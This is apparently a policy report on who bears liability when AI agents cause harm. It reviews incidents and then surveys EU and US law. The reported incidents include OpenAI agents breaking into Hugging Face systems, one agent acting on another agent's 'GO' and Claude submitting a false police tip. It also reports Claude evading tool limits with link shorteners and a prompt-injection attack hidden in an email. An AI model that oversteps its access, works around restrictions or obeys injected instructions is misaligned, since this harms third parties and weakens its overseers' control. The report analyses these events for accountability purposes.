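OpenAI accepted the blame fairly plainly, writing that the incident "should never have occurred" and that some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the case would still raise questions of liability and that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

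OpenAI shut down the internal model, locked away its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and added further barriers between its sandboxes and the internet. After a severe alert, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company also set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. At the end of August, its largest planned training run of this type was still on hold.

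OpenAI is also changing how it trains its agents, evidently because it did not think better containment alone would be enough. New exercises reward agents for stopping when a task is broken and teach them to distrust instructions from other agents. Some agents had already shown better judgement than the rest. One wrote in its reasoning that the activity on the message board was clearly unethical and declined to join in. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO".

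The outside investigation provides only part of the evidence needed to judge fault. There is good independent evidence of what the agents did, but the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of the missed warnings. The three researchers' remit excluded the events in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. METR gives the formal starting date as 26 June, but says that nearly all the records it reviewed were from 7 July or later. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report, though they say any removal that mattered to their conclusions is noted. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use for their experiments.

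### Claude on real websites

Nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) brought the total to four incidents. An outside partner had built all the tests. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

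Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner. The incidents show how shared responsibility can fail, since either company could have checked the connection and apparently neither made sure it was closed. A rule that one named party must test the isolation before each run would have addressed this. Training Claude to stop sooner when its surroundings did not match what it had been told could also have helped, but it is odd to rely on a model to detect that its test is misconfigured.

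In October Anthropic published further cases that it considered much less severe. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to evade limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

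In the best-documented case, an Anthropic process gave Claude Haiku 4.5 randomly selected web pages on 18 July and had it invent and carry out example tasks on them. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the page's form and indicated that it might have information about a killing.

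No attacker was involved, and the model did not have to bypass any restrictions. It had a live web page, an open-ended task and the ability to press "submit". A more cautious model might not have submitted a police form. But whoever set up the process could have blocked all form submissions or used saved copies of the pages, and either would have prevented a real submission whatever the model decided. The restaurant wholesaler would take the same risk if it tested its sales assistant on the real customer list with email switched on.

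The site's records show that the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reported their anger at the delay. Anthropic described the impact of all the cases as minimal. That seems fair for this one, but mostly because a spam filter that Anthropic did not control stopped the tip. The police department replied that unsolved cases involve grieving families, and that technology companies must take all necessary steps to keep false information away from law enforcement.

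Anthropic notified the government agencies involved, briefed the White House, and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The company is also changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an earlier Anthropic measure, an automatic check that blocks an action when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. That check would probably have missed the false tip because internet access was part of the task.

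Anthropic says that most of the October cases involved what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. This complicates the argument for relying on system design, because the limits on the page-fetching tool were a design control and Claude got past them with a link shortener. A weak barrier may stop only models that give up easily, so the designer needs to know how persistent the model is, and the provider is usually the first to find out.

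### Comparing the cases

The last column covers only the Philadelphia tip.

| Question | Replit | MCP | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and the police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who built the model? | Not identified in Replit's apology | Various companies | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Who designed the system? | Replit | The maker of each product, using Anthropic's protocol | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Who set the permissions? | Replit | Product makers and their users | OpenAI | Anthropic |
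| Who suffered the harm? | Lemkin | Potentially, users of the affected products | Hugging Face and several account holders | The police, slightly |
| Who detected it? | Lemkin | OX Security | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Who accepted responsibility? | Replit | Some product makers, for their own products | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| What changed? | Separate databases, better rollback, a planning mode | Repairs to some products, none to the official kits | Isolation, monitoring, rules for stopping, training | No live web access in internal tests, changes to training |
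| Which control would have helped most? | No access to live data during development | A safer default, or approval before settings change | Monitoring, and a halt after the first warnings | No form submissions on live sites |

The last row supports the view that agents need strong controls outside the model, because in each case somebody could have added a fairly ordinary safeguard without waiting for a better model. That doesn't mean customers are responsible for adding it. OpenAI and Anthropic were model provider, system designer and deployer at once, so their cases cannot show how to divide duties between separate companies. Replit was also a supplier, and its customer lost his data. The MCP dispute, if anything, suggests that responsibility lies even further from the customer, with whoever writes a shared standard.

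The Replit case is the closest of the four to the restaurant wholesaler's, because the wholesaler also relies on an agent that another company designed. More cases like it would help in judging the bills that members of Congress have since proposed. Such cases are harder to find because a wholesaler whose agent sends an order history to the wrong person has less reason than OpenAI to publish a technical report.

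We also can't tell from these four cases how often agents cause harm. We chose them because they are well documented, and two come from companies testing their own models under unusual conditions. The Decoder reports that METR has recorded dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Anthropic's search for further break-ins seems closer to a measurement of frequency, since it covered about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious as the four Anthropic already knew about. But only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed enough sign of internet access to need a closer look, and an earlier, narrower search had missed one of those four break-ins. All the records also came from inside Anthropic, so they can't show how agents behave on customers' systems.

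## What does European law require of each party?

Three general European laws apply to AI agents, which have no separate legal category. The AI Act gives each company duties according to its role. The revised Product Liability Directive lets people harmed by a defective product claim compensation without proving fault. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security and reporting duties for products that contain software. Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and what has changed since.

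All three are still taking effect. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The AI Act dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI Act: banned practices and staff AI literacy |
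| 2 August 2025 | AI Act: duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act: transparency rules, and enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: reporting duties |
| 2 December 2026 | AI Act: marking of generated content by systems already on sale before August |
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive: products that reach the market from this day |
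| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk uses, such as recruitment |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: security requirements |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

### Roles in the AI Act

The AI Act uses the word "provider" for two roles. One is the provider of a general-purpose model, which this report calls the model provider. The other is the provider of an AI system, which is whoever develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. In the example, the software firm is the system's provider and the wholesaler is its deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces these definitions, which depend partly on whose name is on the product. If the wholesaler paid a programmer to build an assistant and ran it under its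 own name, it would be both provider and deployer.

Model providers must document their models and tell the firms that build on them what the models can and cannot do. Providers of the most capable models, which the AI Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, secure the model and report serious incidents. A model's autonomy and tool use can determine whether it belongs in this group, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*. The rules for models therefore take agents into account only through the model's general capabilities.

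A voluntary code of practice explains how these providers can comply. It asks them to assign four responsibilities within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking that the arrangements work. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the people in these roles must also get enough staff, money, information and computing power. These measures address the kind of internal failure that preceded the Hugging Face break-in, but they do not divide responsibility between the model provider and the companies that build on its model.

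Supervision is also divided by role. The Commission's AI Office supervises model providers and most systems built by the company that trained the underlying model, which should include Claude Code. National authorities supervise the software firm and the wholesaler. If a weak model and a missing permission check together caused a leak, the AI Office would be responsible for the model and a national authority for the missing check.

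### When a deployer becomes a provider

The Act's strictest rules for systems apply only to those it classes as high-risk. Most of these are for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, exam marking and deciding who gets credit. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, build in logging and human oversight, and make it accurate and resistant to attack.

Answering a wholesaler's sales email is not on the list of high-risk uses. The classification depends on a system's purpose and hardly at all on what it can access. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it can only display the ranking, while the original sales assistant is not, although it could send any customer's records to anyone. This makes sense for preventing discrimination, one of the Act's aims, but it means the Act imposes few requirements on many agents with dangerous access.

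A deployer can take on a provider's duties without meaning to. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists three ways in which a deployer or another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, though a contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards.
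- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

Suppose the wholesaler is hiring drivers, gives the sales assistant access to the applications inbox and has it rank the candidates. The software firm sold the assistant for sales email, so the wholesaler has changed its purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. Once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, the wholesaler will need documentation and tests that it cannot produce alone.

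The software firm would then no longer count as the provider of that system, but under the amended article it would have to give the wholesaler technical documentation, a description of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The firm owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. A careful firm will put that prohibition in its terms, and a wholesaler that overlooks it will take on all the provider's duties without any right to the firm's help.

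The provider of a high-risk system also needs a written agreement with the companies that supply its model, tools and other components. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The AI Office may publish template terms, which would help small firms that cannot negotiate their own with a large model provider. Makers of free and open-source tools, such as an email connector, are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model.

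Whether a modification is "substantial" is harder to determine. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original compliance assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An update to the underlying model might qualify, even if the harness stays the same. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 study by the think tank CERRE, reported that the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

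If the wholesaler had remained a deployer, its duties would have been much lighter. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and tell staff before introducing the system at work. If they suspect that the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. Deployers can meet these duties only if the provider has done its part, since they cannot keep logs that the harness never creates. The duties also don't stop a competent supervisor from approving requests without reading them.

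### What an ordinary office agent has to comply with

Far fewer rules apply to the sales assistant in its normal job. The Act bans some practices, including certain kinds of harmful manipulation, and the designer may need safeguards to keep an agent from engaging in them. The software firm and the wholesaler must both take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI, but since the July amendment they no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level.

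The transparency rules give the café owner some help. Since 2 August 2026, the software firm has had to design the agent so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is already obvious. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* notes that the Commission's guidance on this duty names agents as an example. Providers must also mark AI-generated text so that other software can recognise it. Systems already on sale in August had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule, but *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the extension did not cover the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI.

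None of these rules requires the firm to restrict the assistant to one customer's record, keep a log or ask a person before changing an address. For an office agent outside the high-risk list, the AI Act mainly requires transparency about the use of AI and leaves security to other laws.

The AI Office has not issued separate guidelines on agents. It says on its website that the existing rules cover them, but calls the Commission's thinking "only preliminary". Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) reports that the final transparency guidelines of July 2026 contain specific wording on agents. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*, the draft guidelines on high-risk systems cover agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. A firm presumably could not avoid the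 rules by splitting a recruitment tool into several agents that each look harmless. In November the Act's Advisory Forum was still discussing whether to take up agents or AI companions.

### Product liability

Breaching the AI Act can lead to a fine, but the Act does not provide compensation for victims. The EU's main instrument for compensating them is the Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 law. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the directive's start by one day, so it covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December to write it into national law.

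The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The software firm therefore counts as the assistant's manufacturer. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. She does not have to show that the firm was careless, because liability is without fault. Where technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it.

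A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Several of the Directive's explanations of this test fit agents closely:

- A warning does not make a defective product safe. A model provider that publishes its failure rate under attack does not escape liability by having done so.
- A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.
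- A cybersecurity weakness can itself be a defect.
- The existence of a better product does not prove that an older one was defective, so the arrival of a more resistant model would not by itself condemn every agent running on its predecessor.

The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. This could include a model provider, although a claimant would struggle to show that a model is defective because it fails to resist some prompt injections, since no model resists them all. The software firm is also liable for defects in parts it supplies or agrees to, such as an email connector sold with the assistant. Making it technically possible for the wholesaler to add other connectors does not by itself make the firm liable for them.

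A customer can become a manufacturer here too. Hennis explains in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (2026) that anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Unlike Article 25, this rule does not depend on a high-risk purpose. Suppose the wholesaler connects the assistant to the remote controls of ovens it has sold, and the assistant turns one on in an empty flat and starts a fire. This use adds a new danger and the software firm never foresaw it, so the flat's owner could probably claim against the wholesaler as manufacturer.

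The fire fits the Directive well because it damaged a private person's property. Under the Directive, only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that they do not use for work. The Directive excludes invasions of privacy and pure economic loss, such as lost profit without any physical damage. Most of the harm an office agent can cause falls under one of these exclusions.

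### Security duties for software products

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring the controls that the AI Act leaves out. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to ship products with secure default settings, protect them against unauthorised access, minimise the points open to attack and record security-relevant activity. They must also check the third-party components they use and provide security updates for a support period, normally at least five years. Someone who sells an email connector as downloadable software is also a manufacturer, so the Act gives commercial toolmakers duties that the industry schemes mostly do not.

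The reporting duties already apply, including to products sold earlier. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a weakness in its product, or that a severe security incident has affected the product, must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also send a final report within 14 days after a fix is available or, for an incident, within a month of the fuller notification.

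Whether the Cyber Resilience Act applies depends on how the firm delivers the assistant. If the assistant is an installed program that depends on the firm's own servers, the Act covers both the program and the servers. If the wholesaler's staff only open it in a browser, it is a hosted service, and the Act probably does not apply, though the EU's separate NIS2 rules on network security may. The same assistant can therefore be a product under the compensation rules but not under the Cyber Resilience Act. For high-risk AI systems, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts towards meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity rules.

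### Two errors by the sales assistant

In the first case, a salesperson asks the assistant to tidy duplicate records, and it merges the records of two different customers, both called Harbour Café. One café loses its order history and its Friday delivery goes to the other, so the first café has to close for the evening and loses €900 in takings. In the second case, a retired chef has bought an oven for her home, and an instruction hidden in a stranger's email makes the assistant send the stranger her name, address and order.

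| Law | The merged records | The retired chef's data |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | No duty aimed at this error | No duty aimed at this leak |
| Product Liability Directive | No claim | No claim for the loss of privacy alone |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Probably nothing to report | Software firm reports the attack, if the Act covers its product |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Covers only personal data in the records | Wholesaler reports the leak, and it or the software firm may owe compensation |
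| Contracts | Decide almost everything | Decide which company finally bears the cost |

Hennis considers a nearly identical merger and divides the blame. The developer is responsible for the merging logic if it was faulty, and the company using the agent is responsible for granting write access without a review step and for an untested instruction. This division is sensible, but it gives nobody a claim under the Directive, because the lost history was data used for work and the €900 is pure economic loss.

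The other two laws are not much help with the merger either. The AI Act's oversight and logging rules would have been useful, but they apply only to high-risk systems, and the assistant is not one. The Cyber Resilience Act deals mainly with unauthorised changes to data, but the assistant had permission to edit both records. The café can claim against the wholesaler for the missed delivery, and the wholesaler can claim against the software firm up to the cap in their contract. If the wholesaler's standard terms exclude lost profits and the local courts uphold them, the café bears the €900 loss itself.

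The retired chef is in a much stronger position because of the GDPR, a privacy law that the EU adopted in 2016 without agents in mind. The wholesaler is the *controller*, the company that decides why and how to use her data. It must report the leak to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless a risk to her is unlikely, and must tell her directly if the risk is high. She can claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss. The software firm, which handles the data on the wholesaler's behalf, is also liable if it failed in its own duties, such as keeping the data secure. If both companies are responsible, she can recover the full amount from either, and they can then divide it between themselves.

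The Product Liability Directive could help her only if she suffered worse harm. If the stranger used her address to harass her and a doctor certified a resulting psychological illness, the Directive would cover it as a personal injury. She would still have to connect the illness to a defect in the assistant.

If the assistant had leaked a company's order history, the GDPR would not have protected the company, because its orders are not personal data. Business customers are therefore the main group whose losses are left largely uncovered. They get nothing from the Directive, little from the GDPR and only what they were able to negotiate from their contracts. The EU was also negotiating changes to the GDPR, which were not yet law in August, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

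### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law on compensation, the AI Liability Directive. It would have applied to claims based on fault, which national laws govern and which can cover losses that product liability excludes. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a company had broken a duty of care meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court could have presumed that this breach caused the AI's output unless the company showed otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

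The 2026 incidents have revived the question. Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), an interview podcast, reports that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, see gaps in the law and worry that neither people nor businesses are fully protected when AI companies' experiments harm them. For example, the Product Liability Directive would not compensate Hugging Face, because it is a company, and Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI covering the test. The AI Act also generally exempts testing before a system or model reaches the market, and it is unclear how that exemption applies to a test that was supposed to stay in a sandbox but did not.

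Claimants also have difficulty proving fault in practice. The wholesaler would need to know whether the model, the harness or a connector failed, and its suppliers hold most of that evidence. The rules for obtaining it vary among the 27 member states.

On the other side, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. She may be right about prevention, but a fine under the Act goes to the public budget, not to the café. A better argument for waiting is that no court has yet ruled under the new Product Liability Directive. Another liability law now would overlap with it and add to compliance costs before anyone knows where the remaining gaps are. In the meantime, claimants can still rely on national fault law.

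Reviving the old text unchanged would do little for the wholesaler. The text's disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems. For other systems, it would have presumed a causal link only where a court found that link excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant would still have had to establish a breach of duty. National law would still have decided whether lost profit counts as damage. A new proposal would need to cover agents that are not high-risk and business victims to close the gaps evident from the merged records.

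### The German ruling on Google

National courts are meanwhile applying older law to AI. On 28 May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich issued an interim injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. The summaries had linked two publishing companies to scams and subscription traps. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026) reports that the court found the AI had confused them with other companies. This is much like merging the two Harbour Cafés.

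PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) explains that, for about two decades, German courts had held search engines liable for other people's content only after someone notified them of an obvious violation. The Munich court did not extend that protection to Google's AI Overviews. It reasoned that an overview is separate content attributable to Google, rather than just a display of search results or links to them, according to Connor's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026). The court rejected Google's argument that users could check the answers themselves. Google now faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats the false claims.

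Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, similarly argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, so that the deployer answers for it just as a company answers for the contracts its human representatives sign. He compares the ruling with the case in which a Canadian airline tried to argue that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

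The reasoning extends most easily to what an agent writes. If the sales assistant mixed up two customers and told a supplier that the wrong one was bankrupt, the wholesaler would be in a position like Google's. The email would go out in the wholesaler's name and in the course of its business, and the wholesaler could hardly argue that the supplier should have checked. The reasoning is weaker for an agent's actions, because merging two records or booking a delivery makes no false statement about anyone. A claimant would need a different legal basis.

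The ruling also gives no guidance on dividing liability among several companies, because Google trained the model, designed the product and ran it. The court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities", which suggests that responsibility would fall on the company whose business the agent serves. In the example, that company is the wholesaler, but the court had no reason to consider whether the software firm or the model provider would share responsibility.

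The judgment is an interim decision by a regional court, so it does not bind other courts, and Google has said it will appeal. It orders Google to stop repeating the claims but does not award the publishers damages. Google can comply by changing its own product, but a wholesaler under a similar order would need the software firm to add a check to the assistant, and would risk a fine for every false email sent before then.

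## What does United States law say, and what would the pending bills change?

American courts, like the one in Munich, mostly have to apply law that is older than AI agents. Congress has passed no statute on who must pay when an agent causes harm, so most claims depend on tort law, the rules on when one person must compensate another for an injury. State judges made most of those rules, which differ from state to state. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that companies whose agents do damage might be liable under negligence law, product liability law, and laws against unfair or deceptive practices. He also expects "a lot of confusing case law", according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

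### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, an injured person must show that the defendant owed her reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused her loss. The court examines the conduct of the people who built and ran the agent, so the agent's "intentions" don't matter. If the email about the oven makes the assistant send out another customer's order history, the parties will dispute whether a reasonable software firm would have limited the assistant to the sender's own record, and whether a reasonable wholesaler would have bought a product without that limit.

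American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is careless if its cost, *B*, is lower than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

The wholesaler in the earlier calculation expects one successful attack a year if 2% of attempts succeed. If each successful attack costs $20,000 and limiting the assistant to one record costs $5,000 a year, leaving out the limit is careless, because the expected loss is $20,000 a year. With a better model, on which 0.1% of attempts succeed, the wholesaler expects one successful attack every 20 years. The expected loss falls to $1,000 a year, which is less than the limit costs.

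The result is different for the software firm, which builds the check once for all its customers. If it sells the assistant to 100 wholesalers, the expected losses are still $100,000 a year. As models improve, a single deployer can therefore justify omitting the check long before the firm that designed the product can. But courts rarely put numbers into the formula, and they look closely at what other companies in the industry do, so a published NIST standard could matter a great deal.

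The model provider is harder to hold liable. It would argue that it owed no duty to a café it had never heard of, and that the missing check was the real cause. Its published test results could help either side. They prove that the provider foresaw such attacks, but they also served as a warning to the software firm, which still gave the model access to every customer's record.

Many states also bar negligence claims for purely financial loss, so the café that lost an evening's takings when the assistant merged two customers' records would again depend mainly on its contract with the wholesaler. The retired chef is worse off than in Europe because the United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, and state laws on data breaches mostly cover items such as Social Security and bank account numbers, not a name, an address and an order for an oven.

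### Product liability

A company that sells a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. The defect may be in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. For design defects, many states require the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, so much of the argument about reasonable care applies here too. An alternative design for the sales assistant is easy to describe, since it would have opened only the sender's record.

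The first obstacle is that software may not count as a product. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules and has drafted a model bill for state legislatures, reports that courts are unsure whether to treat AI models as products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida decided in May 2025 that a chatbot app was a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. That reasoning would help a customer sue the software firm, which sold a finished application, but would help less against the model provider, which supplied only the model that the application calls. In the EU, the new Product Liability Directive avoids this argument by treating all software as a product.

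The Institute also complains that model providers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies that can't test or fix the model. The software firm similarly shifts some responsibility to the wholesaler when it caps its own liability. But such a contract binds only the companies that signed it, so it doesn't stop an injured outsider from suing any of them. It mainly affects which company bears the cost in the end.

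### Agency law

Under the rule of *respondeat superior*, an employer is usually liable for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. Schneier's proposal to treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it would extend this idea to software. But as the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out, the employer is liable only if the employee committed a tort, which is a breach of a legal duty. An AI agent has no legal duties, so it cannot easily meet this condition.

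A court could get around this by pretending the agent is human and asking whether a person who did the same thing would have committed a tort. The Institute objects that this fiction encourages courts to overlook differences between people and AI systems, and would rather give agents legal duties of their own. A clerk who emailed one customer's orders to another because a stranger told him to would obviously be careless. The model behind the sales assistant does the same thing in a small, known share of attacks, however well its provider trained it, and comparing it with a clerk doesn't help a court decide what share is acceptable.

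It is also unclear who the assistant's employer would be. The wholesaler gives it daily work, but the software firm wrote its standing instructions and can change them at any time. Courts have faced a similar question when one company lends a worker to another. They usually look at who controlled the work that went wrong, but with an agent, both companies controlled it.

The law is clearer on contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, software can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. If the assistant accepts an order at last year's price, the wholesaler will probably have to honour it.

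### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Canadian airline attempted roughly that defence when it described its chatbot as a separate legal entity.

AB 316 covers the model provider, the software firm and the wholesaler alike, without ranking their responsibility. It leaves their other defences intact. The wholesaler may still argue that the software firm left out a permission check, and the firm may still argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack or that the wholesaler granted too much access. AB 316 also creates no new claim, so a customer still has to prove negligence or a defect. She cannot recover damages if every company took reasonable care and sold nothing defective.

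### Why hacking law fits badly

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond the access allowed. It fits the stranger who wrote the email about the oven reasonably well, because he wanted records he had no right to see, but it fits much less well when no person wanted the access, as in OpenAI's unintended break-in at Hugging Face. According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), prosecutors must show that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised.

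Leonard Bailey, who once ran a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not look to the current CFAA for such cases. To show how odd this result is, Ohm told the senators that the published accounts of the break-in would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagrees with Bailey. He accepts that the first company whose agents broke out of a test could plead ignorance, but thinks that after several incidents no company can claim not to know what its agents might do. That is a good argument for calling a company careless or even reckless, but it seems weaker under the CFAA, because knowing that agents sometimes break into systems is different from knowing that one is breaking into a particular system now. The CFAA also lets victims sue for their losses, but they face much the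 same problem of proof.

State hacking laws may offer another route. On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law over the Hugging Face break-in. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not seeking damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". If the group wins, the order could matter more than a single payment, because a company that breaches an injunction can be in contempt of court even if it didn't mean to breach it.

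### State laws for frontier developers

Three states have passed safety laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The dates and duties below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
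| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

None of these laws imposes duties on a company just because it builds agents from someone else's model. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's law uses the same revenue figure. SB 53 would not cover the software firm, however many California wholesalers bought its assistant.

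The laws also aim at much larger harms than a leaked order history. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. That focus is sensible for a law about the most powerful models, but it means that the states with the most developed AI safety rules regulate the model provider, which is furthest from the wholesaler's customer records. They leave the system designer and the deployer, which are closer to those records, to tort law, contracts and general privacy law. The laws provide for fines that the state collects, not compensation for the people harmed.

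### Is existing law enough?

The Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, also thinks existing liability law works better than new regulation.

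There is a good economic argument for relying on liability. A regulator would have to decide in advance which checks each kind of agent needs, such as a sales assistant or a coding agent, and its list would soon be out of date. A company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to work out the right checks for itself. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) similarly argues that liability rewards companies for finding and fixing dangers before release. But the incentive works only if courts would make the company pay, the company has the money, and victims can discover whose software harmed them.

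Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also considers new laws premature. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, Ferguson said that companies describe agents in human terms to escape responsibility for them. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would wonder what to do about the tool (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports his message that businesses using agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong.

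Bessent and Ferguson agree that existing law is enough, but Bessent would hold the creator liable, while Ferguson's comparison suggests looking first to the user. Ferguson took a similar view in 2024 when, as an FTC commissioner, he opposed penalising Rytr for a writing tool that could produce fake reviews, because any misuse would have been by other people. The FTC cancelled its order against Rytr after he became chair.

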